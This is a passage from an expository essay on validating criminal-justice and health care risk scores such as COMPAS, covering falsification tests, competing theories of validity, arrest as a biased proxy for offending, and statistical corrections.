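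3. For everyone else, the evaluator calculates a *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions. One common choice is log loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability that the recalibrated score gave to what really happened.
4. The evaluator subtracts each person's loss on the permissible outcome from the loss on the impermissible one. A positive difference, Δ, means that the score did better on the permissible outcome.
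5. The evaluator ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks with the signs restored: W = Σ sign(Δ) × rank(|Δ|). If W is higher than chance would produce 5 percent of the time, the score passes.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a score predicts new arrests better than it predicts being under 25. A 40-year-old man is arrested again. His recalibrated score implies a 60 percent chance of a new arrest and a 30 percent chance of being under 25. The log loss is −ln(0.6), or 0.51, for the arrest and −ln(0.7), or 0.36, for age. Subtracting the arrest loss from the age loss gives −0.15, so his case is slight evidence against the tool.

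If there are several permissible outcomes, the evaluator ranks each person's losses from smallest (1) to largest, then averages the rank of the impermissible outcome across everyone. With three permissible outcomes, that average would be 2.5 if the score predicted all four outcomes equally well. The evaluator then shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes many times and counts how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one. For a group of tests, Coston uses Holm's correction, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each larger one. With two tests, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05.

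Recalibration can change the test's result. Coston tried the test on law school data with a model that predicted first-year grades. About half the students had above-median grades, but 93 percent were white. Without recalibration, the model passed because its predictions were too low to look like good predictions of race in a group that was nearly all white. After recalibration, it failed because its scores predicted race well, with an AUC of 0.89. Its AUC for the grades it was meant to predict was only 0.63.

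A failed test is inconclusive. The score may follow the impermissible outcome as closely as the permissible one, or the sample may be too small to show the difference. The procedure limits the chance that a bad score passes, but not the chance that a good one fails. Coston warns against confusing the probability that a bad score fails the test with the probability that a score that failed is bad. The COMPAS score, for instance, failed for both age and race, but that alone doesn't prove that it measures either one. After a failure, Coston recommends collecting more data and then reconsidering the choice of outcome, rather than adjusting the model until it passes.

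Recalibration also doesn't fix a problem with rare outcomes, which have low losses even when the score carries no information about them. If 8 percent of people have some trait, giving everyone an 8 percent chance produces an average log loss of 0.28. If half of people have it, giving everyone a 50 percent chance produces an average loss of 0.69. In the law school data, Coston also tested whether the model predicted high family income, which about 8 percent of applicants had. The AUC for income was only 0.54, close to guessing, compared with 0.65 for final grades. The model still failed the test, with a lower loss on income than on grades for 92 percent of applicants. About the same share didn't have high family incomes, so the failure probably reflects the rarity of high incomes more than the model's ability to predict them.

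The same effect may partly explain another result. Coston tested a model whose training was meant to hide race. It also failed the test, although its predictions correlated at only 0.10 with race and at 0.14 to 0.21 with the three permissible outcomes.

The problem can also let a bad score pass. Suppose 10 percent of defendants are arrested for a violent crime and half of all defendants belong to some group. A score that predicts neither outcome has an average loss of 0.33 on the arrests and 0.69 on group membership, so it would pass with enough data. Evaluators should therefore also check how much the score improves on guessing the overall rate of each outcome, and report the AUC for both.

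### Predictive, hypothesis and consequential validity

Jacobs and Wallach define *predictive validity* more narrowly than most studies of risk tools do. Under their definition, scores should predict other things related to the construct that the developers didn't build into the tool. Testing a tool on cases the developers set aside guards against over-fitting, but it reuses the same recorded outcome, so it can show only how well a model of arrests predicts the arrests of new people. Convictions are a little more independent, but most begin with an arrest.

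A more informative test compares the score with data from a different source. Coston and colleagues describe a study of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that Allegheny County uses for reports of abuse and neglect. The tool estimates the risk that the county will remove a child from home. Its developers found that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury during the follow-up period, and concluded that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm. Hospitals don't decide on removals, so this evidence is stronger than another test against removals. But it doesn't show that the score is equally good for neglect, which often leaves no injury.

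The outside measure doesn't have to come later in time. In the health care case, the researchers compared predicted costs with patients' health, a measure the model didn't use. The model failed the test of predictive validity because Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health.

*Hypothesis validity* is the degree to which scores support substantively interesting hypotheses about the construct. To test it, the evaluator checks whether a well-supported finding from other research also appears in the scores. For example, if trials had shown that a treatment program reduces reoffending, people who completed it should have lower risk afterwards. If a tool uses only age and criminal history, its scores could not reflect that change. This limitation wouldn't matter much for a forecast made on the day of arrest, but it would matter to a parole board that wants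 to know whether a prisoner has made progress.

Some hypotheses can't provide evidence of validity because they are built into the tool. Older people have lower scores on the COMPAS violence scale partly because the formula subtracts points for age, so that pattern isn't evidence of validity. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the line between hypothesis validity and predictive validity is unclear, and some traditions merge them.

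*Consequential validity* concerns whether the consequences of using the scores are acceptable. Evaluators can compare decisions and outcomes before and after an agency adopts a tool, separately for different groups. Messick also suggests comparing the proposed use of a test with other ways to reach the same goal. For example, a court that wants to reduce missed hearings could compare detaining people with high scores with sending everyone reminders. If reminders prevent as many missed hearings, detention is hard to justify even if the scores are accurate.

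Using a score can also change what it measures. Jacobs and Wallach describe schools that taught to the test after districts began to rate teachers by their students' results. Similarly, if completing a course lowers a prisoner's risk score, prisoners may take courses to lower their scores, and course completion may then be less predictive than it was in the original data.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that a tool that uses arrests as a proxy for crime can only exacerbate racist policing practices. That seems too strong as a general claim. The tool may repeat the disparities in arrests, but whether it makes outcomes worse depends on what judges would have decided without it, which an evaluator would have to measure.

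### The dispute over what validity is

Researchers could agree on the results of all seven checks and still disagree about whether a tool is valid, because they define validity differently.

Messick defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. The judgment is about what the scores mean rather than about the test itself. One of Messick's six aspects of validity, whether scores keep their meaning in other groups, settings and tasks, has no separate place in Jacobs and Wallach's list. Messick rejects "consequential validity" as a separate type, but includes consequences in the overall judgment on narrower terms than Jacobs and Wallach do. For Messick, harm counts against validity when it comes from something the test leaves out or wrongly includes, but harm from an accurate score is a problem of social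 policy. Suppose a tool correctly finds that homeless defendants miss more hearings, and a judge jails them for it. Messick's rule would put the fault in the policy, while Jacobs and Wallach say that people shouldn't use measurements whose consequences compromise values they want to uphold.

The best argument for Messick's view that validity includes consequences is that values are already part of a score's meaning. Calling a scale "risk of recidivism" instead of "chance of a new arrest" affects how judges treat people, and Messick argues that including consequences makes such choices explicit. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom and colleagues reply that this confuses separate questions about what validity means, how researchers can find out whether a test has it, and when people should use the test. Messick (1979) had made a similar distinction in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*,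 treating the adequacy of a measure as a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use as an ethical one. An agency can answer both questions under either definition. But when an expert tells a court that a tool is "valid", the judge needs to know whether the expert has considered the consequences.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, holds that researchers validate a proposed interpretation or use of scores, and not the test itself. They write out the argument that leads from people's answers to the conclusion, with every assumption, and then judge whether it is coherent, complete and plausible. More ambitious claims need more support. For a high COMPAS score, the argument might run as follows:

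- The answers and records are accurate.
- People with such answers and records are more likely than others to have a new arrest.
- New arrests follow new crimes closely enough.
- Keeping this person in prison would prevent some of those crimes at an acceptable cost.

An agency that only forecasts arrests needs the first two claims, while a parole board that refuses release based on the score needs all four. This account is probably the most practical for an agency because it shows which evidence is missing for a particular decision.

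Messick replies that an argument may be incomplete or miss the point. In 1992 Kane had listed seven assumptions behind an example test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick observed that none of them covered how the total score let strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Developers of a risk tool could similarly leave out the assumption that links arrests to crime. Messick offers the six aspects as a checklist to catch such gaps. The position of Borsboom and colleagues raises a deeper objection. If a test is valid only when it actually measures the attribute, as they hold, then a careful argument that convinces everybody can still be wrong.

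Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, since heat makes the mercury expand. They want researchers to study this kind of process instead of correlations with other attributes. The strength of their account is that it explains why correlations can mislead. Two tools built on arrests agree because policing affects both, and that agreement does not make them measures of offending.

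Risk scores fit badly with the idea that a construct causes its indicators. The COMPAS violence formula includes age, and a tendency toward violence doesn't cause a person's age. The chance of an arrest in the next two years also can't cause a conviction five years ago. A developer could answer that a lasting disposition to offend caused the old conviction and will cause future crimes, but would then need evidence that this disposition exists and accounts for the differences in scores.

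Messick had already argued against treating validity as a property of a test, because scores depend on the people who take the test and the setting as well as the questions. People may answer the same drug questionnaire honestly in a clinic but guardedly before sentencing. Borsboom and colleagues could accept this by limiting the causal claim to one setting. Their definition is less helpful when people disagree about what the attribute is, as they do about "risk", because researchers can't test whether an attribute causes the scores until they know which attribute they mean.

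On the *actuarial* view, none of this is necessary, because a risk tool needs only to forecast well. It works like an insurer's table of death rates, forecasting an event from the records of similar people. In the COMPAS documentation that Jacobs and Wallach quote, Northpointe calls actuarial risk assessment "an objective method of estimating the likelihood of reoffending." *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* describes a similar idea among testing theorists in the first half of the twentieth century, who treated validity as a statistical index. The actuarial view deals easily with the items that trouble Borsboom and colleagues, since age can improve a forecast without being caused by anything that the tool measures. Even Messick accepts part of this view. He holds that if a test's only purpose is to predict performance in a job that requires reading, then the reading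 skill it demands is relevant and valid, whatever the test's name.

Messick argues that a single correlation between a test and a criterion can't establish the test's validity, because researchers must also ask what the criterion represents. Jacobs and Wallach object to the word "objective", since developers made assumptions when they chose arrests as the outcome, two years as the time frame, and the items to include. Forecasts also depend on what officials do. Coston and colleagues point out that developers see new arrests only for defendants whom a judge released, so a tool's accuracy for them doesn't show that it is accurate for the rest. Accuracy therefore supports only the claim that people with a given score, released under similar conditions, have a certain rate of new arrests.

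## When the recorded outcome is not the intended one

Developers usually test a risk tool against the same type of record that they used to build it, such as arrests. If the arrest record has random gaps, the test will make the tool look somewhat worse than it is. If the gaps are systematic, the test can't reveal them, because the model has learned the same pattern of gaps that the test data contain.

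### Two groups with the same rate of offending

Suppose 1,000 people live in a lightly policed area and 1,000 in a heavily policed one. In each group, 300 people commit one new offense within two years. Police arrest 50 percent of these offenders in the lightly policed area and 80 percent in the heavily policed area.

| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
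| Offenders whom police arrest | 150 | 240 |
| Rate of new offenses | 30% | 30% |
| Rate of new arrests | 15% | 24% |

A score is *calibrated* to arrest if police go on to arrest 15 percent of the people who score 15, 24 percent of those who score 24, and so on. A calibrated score averages 15 in the lightly policed group and 24 in the heavily policed one, a 9-point gap between groups that offend at the same rate. The tool can produce most of this gap without using a person's address, because the number of past arrests also reflects local policing.

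An auditor with only arrest data would find nothing wrong with this tool, but would reject one that gave everyone the correct 30 percent, because its estimates would look 15 points too high in one group and 6 points too high in the other.

The size of the gap depends on several assumptions. Let r be the share of a group that reoffends, p the chance that police arrest someone who reoffends, and f the chance that they arrest someone who doesn't. Then

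arrest rate = r × p + (1 − r) × f

The example sets r to 30 percent in both groups and f to zero. If police also arrested 5 percent of the people in the heavily policed area who had not reoffended, the arrest rate there would be 27.5 percent and the gap 12.5 points. If police were more likely to arrest offenders in the lightly policed area, the gap would reverse. If f stayed at zero but 48 percent of the lightly policed group reoffended, police would arrest 24 percent of both groups, and there would be no gap in the scores even though the groups' reoffending rates differed by 18 points.

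The example also assumes that each offender commits only one offense. If each commits three, and each offense carries the same independent chance of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, in the lightly policed area and 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, in the heavily policed one. The arrest rates are then 26.3 and 29.8 percent, so the gap shrinks to 3.5 points. Arrest is therefore a less distorted proxy for frequent offending than for a single offense.

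### Whether arrest rates per offense differ by race

In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a review of the field, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) found that most research testing risk tools for racial bias effectively treats arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. They also found that few researchers had tried to measure how much racially biased arrest records bias the tools.

One common defense is to count only arrests for violent crime. Victims often report violence, while police find drug possession mainly where they look for it, so arrests for violence should depend less on where officers patrol and whom they stop. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tests this with police records of violent offenses in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. The records come from the National Incident-Based Reporting System, which includes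 incidents that didn't lead to an arrest. They also describe the offenders, so the researchers could calculate how often offenses by people of each race led to an arrest.

Fogliato and colleagues found that the size and even the direction of the racial disparity depended on characteristics of the crime, and that arrest rates varied widely between places and types of offense.

Differences between places can produce a racial gap in arrest rates even when no police department treats Black and White suspects differently. In a hypothetical example, one department makes an arrest in 60 percent of violent cases and another in 35 percent. If the first department handles 84 percent of the White offenders' cases and 28 percent of the Black offenders' cases, the overall arrest rates are 56 percent for White offenders and 42 percent for Black offenders. Critics of arrest data usually have the opposite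 disparity in mind. If 30 percent of each group committed one recorded violent offense, a score calibrated to arrest would average 16.8 percent for the White group and 12.6 percent for the Black group, understating the Black group's offending more than the White group's. A tool built on data from only one of the departments wouldn't have this distortion.

The study covers only offenses that police recorded. The chance of arrest per offense is the chance that police record the offense multiplied by the chance that a recorded offense leads to arrest. If the two hypothetical departments recorded 60 percent of violent offenses by White people and 80 percent of those by Black people, the chance of arrest per offense would be 33.6 percent for both groups. Also, when police make no arrest, the suspect's race has to come from a victim or witness, so offenses that nobody saw are hard to include.

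The defense of violent-crime data is therefore partly right. Among the violent offenses that police recorded, the racial disparity in arrests had no consistent direction. But the chance of an arrest varied widely by place and type of offense, so arrests are an uneven record even of violent crime.

Drug crime looks more like the two-group example. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) uses a national survey that asks people about their own drug use, drug selling and drunk driving. Among men who reported these offenses, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than White men to have been arrested. A tool that predicts any new arrest mixes violent and drug offenses, so the direction of its overall error may depend on how many of the arrests in its data were for drugs.

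### How much the scores might change

Zilka and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect on real tools. They calculated scores for a sample of 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, on two scales of the Public Safety Assessment, Virginia's pretrial tool and a British reconviction scale. They then compared Black and White people of the same sex and age band with similar numbers of arrests for each type of crime. Black people scored higher by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range.

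Next they estimated the crimes that the records miss. For each type of crime and each combination of age, sex and race, they divided the number of arrests by the arrest rate in national surveys. For example, 20 arrests at an arrest rate of 5 percent imply 400 crimes, 380 of them unrecorded. They assigned the unrecorded crimes to people in the sample at random, with more going to people who had more arrests for the same crime. When they matched people on this estimated total instead of arrests, the gap between Black and White people grew to between 4.5 and 11 percent of the range.

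The gap grew because these tools count arrests, and a Black person and a White person with the same estimated number of crimes usually had different numbers of arrests. This follows almost automatically from the simulation's arrest rates, so the study is mainly evidence about the size of the effect. On the Public Safety Assessment's 1-to-6 scale for new arrests, the average gap rose from about 0.06 to 0.36 points.

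The estimate for Black and White people was fairly stable when the researchers varied how they assigned the unrecorded crimes. The estimate for Hispanic people was much less stable, partly because the victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate separate arrest rates. The researchers also had to apply national arrest rates to one county, and they know of no public data on how closely a person's unrecorded crimes track their arrests.

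### A case where researchers could check the target

Health is easier to observe than offending. The health care model mentioned earlier used a patient's future medical costs as a proxy for medical need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with their costs, diagnoses and laboratory results.

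The model looked fair when judged by cost. At the median score, Black patients later averaged $5,147 in medical costs and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically enrolled patients in extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score. Black patients had $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost necessarily understated their needs.

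Black patients made up 17.7 percent of patients above the cutoff for automatic enrollment. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing the healthiest White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, this raised the Black share to 46.5 percent.

The 46.5 percent measures the disparity, and a new model probably wouldn't reach it, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was supposed to forecast. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted total cost and 26.7 percent under one that predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model predicted cost less accurately. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5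 percent for the cost model.

Diagnosed chronic conditions are also a proxy, because patients with less access to care may go undiagnosed, in which case the true gap is larger. The laboratory results are useful because a blood sugar reading doesn't depend on a doctor's judgment, though the patient still has to take the test.

### Outcomes that a decision hides

Criminal justice and child welfare data also lack some outcomes. Nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released, or whether a child removed from home would have come to harm there.

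Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and police arrest 140 of them, or 20 percent. If judges had released all 1,000, the arrest rate could have been anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the 300 detained people would have been arrested, to 44 percent, if all of them would have been. The data can't narrow that range without further assumptions, and a tool built only on the 700 is least informative about the people judges consider most dangerous. Judges may also use information that isn't in the file. *Man and machine* gives expressions of remorse and gang tattoos as examples. If judges detain people with threatening messages on their phones, released defendants will be safer than detained ones with the same age and record, and the tool will underestimate the risk of detained people.

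A decision can also change the outcome or the way officials record it. A child removed from a home may be uninjured because of the removal, so the lack of injuries doesn't show that the home was safe. When a child welfare model predicts foster placement as a proxy for harm, the recorded outcome is the agency's own decision.

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) found a sign of the same problem in the health care data. Among patients outside the extra-care program, the cost proxy wrongly indicated high need for 37 percent of those without high need and missed 39 percent of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64 and 13 percent. The researchers suggest that enrolled patients get closer supervision, which raises their costs. But selection could produce a similar pattern, because the hospital enrolled people partly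 on their predicted costs.

### Several proxies and a range of assumptions

The most direct remedy is to measure the intended outcome, even for a small part of the population. An agency that can't do this can build the model several times with different proxies and compare who ends up in the highest-risk group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. A large difference, like the one between 14.1 and 26.7 percent, means the choice of outcome matters more than the accuracy figures suggest. A small difference is reassuring only if the proxies have different faults, and arrests and convictions share most of theirs. Likewise, a score that mainly follows policing could pass Coston's test with several permissible outcomes if all of those outcomes depend on policing.

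*Sensitivity analysis* means repeating a calculation under a range of assumptions to see which conclusions change. In the two-group example, an auditor would know the arrest rates of 15 and 24 percent but not the chance of arrest per offense. Dividing the arrest rate by each plausible value of that chance gives the implied rate of offending.

| Assumed chance of arrest, lightly / heavily policed | Implied offending, lightly policed | Implied offending, heavily policed |
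|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 30% | 48% |
| 60% / 60% | 25% | 40% |
| 50% / 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% / 80% | 37.5% | 30% |

The heavily policed group offends more unless its chance of arrest per offense is at least 1.6 times that of the other group (24/15). People who disagree about the tool can look for evidence on that ratio. The analysis doesn't show which row is correct, and it is misleading if the true value lies outside the range tested.

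Sensitivity analysis can also help developers choose predictors. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) proved in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that adding a predictor can make a model worse at predicting the true outcome when the proxy's error is systematic. If a predictor is positively related to the proxy but negatively related to the true outcome, once the other predictors are held fixed, a linear model trained on the proxy will predict the true outcome better without it. Developers usually assume that more information can't hurt, which is true on average when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random error.

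Adding neighborhood to a model that predicts arrest may make it worse at predicting offending. Suppose two people each have four past arrests, and police catch 80 percent of offenses in the first person's neighborhood and 50 percent in the second's. Four arrests then imply about five offenses by the first person and about eight by the second. The first person has probably offended less, but is more likely to be arrested for any new offense. Adding neighborhood to the model therefore raises the first person's score, even though that person has the lower risk of offending.

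Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed district. Because they couldn't observe offending, they simulated it with the formula

chance of a new offense = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−1 − age/100 + arrests/2 + ρ × Z)))

where Z is 1 for heavily policed districts and 0 for others, and ρ is the assumed effect of the district on offending. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance is 43 percent if ρ is 0, and in a heavily policed district it is 31 percent if ρ is −0.5 and 55 percent if ρ is 0.5. The smaller model predicted simulated offending better when ρ was negative, and the larger one did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The arrest data can't show which value is right, so developers have to defend one with other evidence.

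In the health care data, the same researchers could check the result without simulating the target. A model that predicted costs from current health alone identified more high-need patients and selected more Black patients than one that also used past costs and demographics, regardless of how many places the program had.

### Correcting the outcome with a measurement-error model

If developers know how often the record is wrong, they can correct for it. Let R be a person's chance of the true outcome and P the chance of the recorded one. Let α be the share of people without the true outcome whose record wrongly shows it, and β the share of people with it whose record misses it. Then

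P = (1 − β) × R + α × (1 − R)

and solving for R gives

R = (P − α) / (1 − α − β)

With α at zero, the calculation gives the correct 30 percent for both groups. The lightly policed group has a β of 0.5, which gives 0.15/0.5, and the heavily policed group has a β of 0.2, which gives 0.24/0.8.

Guerdan and colleagues make this correction during training by changing the penalty for wrong predictions. With α at zero and β at 0.5, police miss one offender for each one they arrest, and the missed offender is wrongly labeled a non-offender in the data. The formula therefore counts each arrest as two offenders and subtracts one person from those without an arrest.

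The method requires α and β, which can't be estimated from arrest records alone. Guerdan and colleagues propose using *anchors*, cases where outside knowledge supplies the true rate. Among people certain not to have the outcome, α is the share whose records show it. Among people certain to have the outcome, β is the share whose records miss it. A survey estimate of the population's average true rate can replace one of these groups. In medicine, a biopsy can confirm that someone has a disease, but nobody is certain to reoffend. For crime, developers would probably need a survey estimate and a group that hardly ever offends.

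The basic version also assumes that α and β are the same for everyone who received the same decision, which is not true in the two-group example. An analyst who pooled the two groups would find that police miss 35 percent of offenders. Dividing both arrest rates by 0.65 gives 23.1 percent for the lightly policed group and 36.9 percent for the heavily policed one, so the correction would widen the false gap from 9 points to almost 14. Guerdan and colleagues note that their method can use error rates that vary between people, but developers would then have to estimate more rates.

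In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) objects to technical remedies more generally, arguing that excluding predictors linked to race, or adjusting a model to equalize its predictions, is superficial at best because any prediction from the past carries past inequality into the future. This is a strong objection to expecting a better measure to remove disparities, since a perfect measure of offending will still show a gap if poverty really causes more offending in one group. It is a weaker objection to correcting the outcome to improve validity, because a gap created by mismeasurement calls for a different response than a real one.

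### Estimating what would have happened

*Counterfactual evaluation* estimates how a tool would perform if everyone received the same decision, such as release. One method gives more weight to released people who resemble those judges usually detain. Suppose 500 defendants have short records and 500 have long ones. Judges release 450 of those with short records, and police arrest 10 percent of them. Judges release only 100 of those with long records, and police arrest 40 percent of them. The arrest rate among released people is 85/550, or 15.5 percent. If each released person with a long record counts as five people, and each with a short record as 1.11, the estimated arrest rate if all 1,000 defendants were released is 25 percent.

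This works only if released and detained people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk, which fails if judges act on threats that aren't in the file. Every type of defendant must also have some chance of release. If judges never release people charged with murder, there are no released murder defendants to give more weight to. Releasing people at random would avoid the first problem, but few courts would do it. Economists have instead used courts that assign cases to judges almost at random, and compared defendants who got lenient judges with those who got strict ones.

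Weighting alone still produces a forecast of arrest, so Guerdan and colleagues combined it with the correction for measurement error. They tested the combination on 60,000 simulated cases with known true outcomes. In one setting, the record missed 40 percent of true outcomes and contained no false ones.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true outcome under the decision in question | 77% |
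| Both corrections, with known error rates | 74% |
| Both corrections, with estimated error rates | 69% |
| Trained on the true outcome, ignoring the decisions | 62% |
| Separate models for each decision, with no correction for errors | 51% |

When the record was wrong 20 percent of the time in both directions, the model without a correction for errors was slightly more accurate (75 percent) than the one with both corrections and known error rates (73 percent). Errors that are equally common in both directions don't change which outcome is more likely for a person, so there was little to correct. The anchors held exactly in the simulation, by design, and accuracy still fell when the method had to estimate the error rates, so an agency with weaker anchors should expect a larger loss.

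## What the validity evidence shows for criminal justice tools

Most validation studies of criminal justice tools test whether scores predict a recorded outcome, such as a new arrest or conviction. *Man and machine* brings together three systematic reviews of these studies.

| Review | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six pretrial tools (2021) | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing tools (2022), all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
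| The same review, studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Nine tools in 13 countries (2012) | Average of 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violent and 0.74 for sexual offending |

In the sample with an AUC of 0.42, the tool ranked people slightly worse than chance. The range of AUCs narrows in the larger studies, so the extremes come mostly from small samples.

If a tool has an AUC of 0.70, a person who later has the outcome scores higher than a person who doesn't in about 70 percent of pairs. But a judge needs to know how likely the outcome is for a particular defendant, and that depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Suppose police will arrest 50 of 1,000 defendants for a violent crime, and a tool predicts these arrests with an AUC of 0.72. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups and a court flags the 200 highest scorers, about 24 of them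 will be arrested for a violent crime and 176 won't. The other 26 people arrested for a violent crime will be among the 800 the court didn't flag.

A flagged person therefore has a 12 percent chance of a violent arrest, against about 3 percent for everyone else. That difference is useful for deciding whom to supervise more closely, but it is a much weaker basis for detention. A court that detained all 200 flagged people would hold about seven who would not have had a violent arrest for each one who would.

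### Why the tools are hard to rank

*Man and machine* finds that the tools have predictive power, but that the evidence is too weak to show which predict best or how well they would work elsewhere. The studies differ in design and in the statistics they report, and very few report calibration. An AUC also depends on the people in the study. A tool will usually have a higher AUC on a mixture of first-time defendants and people with long records than on people with long records alone, because the second group varies less. A tool with an AUC of 0.73 in one county may therefore be no better than a tool with 0.66 in another. The fairest comparison would test both tools on the same people and the same outcome.

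According to the review, outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates, are more trustworthy, but officials still affect those records. For a recent trial in Utah, *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) counted a missed date only if the court issued a warrant for it, so a lenient judge could make a defendant's record look better.

### What the COMPAS score predicts

Coston used ProPublica's data from Broward County to check how well COMPAS deciles predict a new arrest within two years and how well they predict two things the tool isn't supposed to measure.

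| | New arrest | Under 25 | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.702 | 0.690 | 0.679 |
| Correlation with the decile | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Share of the top-scoring 10 percent | 73% | 33% | 75% |
| Share of the top-scoring 25 percent | 68% | 31% | 71% |

The AUCs are similar, so a randomly chosen defendant under 25 scores higher than an older one almost as often as a defendant with a new arrest scores higher than one without.

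Coston then ran the falsification test, which recalibrates the score for each outcome and compares the losses. COMPAS narrowly failed on race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against the 0.025 threshold that Holm's correction sets for the smaller of two p-values. The p-value for age was close to 1. The test therefore did not establish discriminant validity for either race or age.

The result for race is too close to the threshold to be strong evidence. If Coston had tested race alone, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed. Tables in Coston's appendix also list the race comparison as a pass, with a p-value near 0. Whether COMPAS passes shouldn't depend on whether the evaluator also tested age.

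The failure for age is much clearer, but it probably reflects the test more than COMPAS. The average log loss was 0.14 higher for new arrests than for being under 25. In the Broward data, about 45 percent of defendants had a new arrest and only about a fifth were under 25. Predicting these overall rates for every defendant, without using the scores, would give an average loss of 0.69 for arrests and 0.51 for age, a gap of about 0.17. The COMPAS score narrowed this gap slightly, so it improved on the overall rates more for arrests than for age. To pass, even a score with no information about age would probably have needed an AUC above 0.8 for new arrests.

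Younger people do reoffend more, so an accurate score should rank them as higher risk on average. Coston says the concern is whether the score contains any signal beyond age, not whether developers may use age. The test doesn't measure that extra signal directly, because it compares how well one score predicts two outcomes.

If 60 percent of defendants under 25 and 40 percent of the others have a new arrest, a score that only marked people as under 25 would have an AUC of about 0.57 for new arrests. COMPAS reaches 0.70, so it must reflect more than that cutoff, though finer differences in age and the number of past arrests could account for much of the gap. A better test would check whether higher scores still go with more arrests among people of the same age.

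Race is different because it isn't an input and no one defends it as a legitimate predictor. The score could still correlate with race for several reasons. Black defendants may have more recorded arrests for the same conduct. They also tend to be younger in American criminal data, as *Man and machine* notes, so any formula that uses age will give them somewhat higher scores. Coston's figures can't separate these explanations, and they cover only defendants who had the chance to reoffend.

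### Simple models and rival tools

Coston cites studies in which models that used only age and prior offenses predicted about as well as more complex ones. This raises doubt about the need for the full COMPAS assessment, which has 137 items and takes an hour. *Man and machine* similarly describes mixed evidence that machine learning outperforms older statistical formulas at this task, possibly because the data contain only a few simple predictors.

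The most obvious explanation is that items other than age and prior offenses add almost nothing. But random error in arrest records lowers the AUC of every tool, so a model that captured real differences in offending could score no higher than one based on those two items. Validation against arrests can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, predictive accuracy alone is a poor justification for an hour-long interview, and an agency that wants one needs another reason, such as choosing a treatment program.

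Untrained people have sometimes matched the tools. In a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, volunteers did relatively well at predicting reoffending from short descriptions. *Man and machine* attributes this partly to the volunteers being told after each answer whether they were right. In studies without that feedback, people did considerably worse. Participants in all of these studies also saw a short list of relevant facts, while a judge has to find them among police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments.

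Convergent evidence is even weaker. The LSI-R is an obvious comparison for COMPAS, but both tools cover criminal history, associates and drug problems, and researchers usually check both against arrests or convictions. A high correlation between them would therefore be weak evidence that either is valid, though a low one would be a bad sign for at least one of them.

Two tools with similar accuracy can disagree about individuals. COMPAS deciles correlate with new arrests at 0.36. If another tool did equally well, and the two scores were related only through their correlation with new arrests, they would correlate with each other at only 0.13 (0.36 × 0.36). With normally distributed scores, about 30 percent of the people in the top quarter on one tool would be in the top quarter on the other, compared with 25 percent by chance. Real tools share items and should agree more than this. Still,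 a conflict like the one in *State v. Gordon*, where one tool rated the defendant high risk and another average, doesn't necessarily mean that either tool is less accurate than its published AUC.

### Whether a score means the same for each group

A risk score means the same thing about arrests for two groups if people with that score have new arrests at the same rate in both. In 2016, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp tested this for the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use. They found that Black and White people with the same score had about the same chance of a new arrest. But Black people had higher scores on average, mostly because of criminal history, so a policy that tied harsher treatment to high scores would still affect them more often.

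Many other studies instead compare AUCs by race. AUCs can be equal even when the same score means a different level of risk in each group. If a developer added 10 points to every score in one group, the AUC within that group wouldn't change, because the ranking would stay the same. But a score of 40 would now mean a lower risk in that group than in the other.

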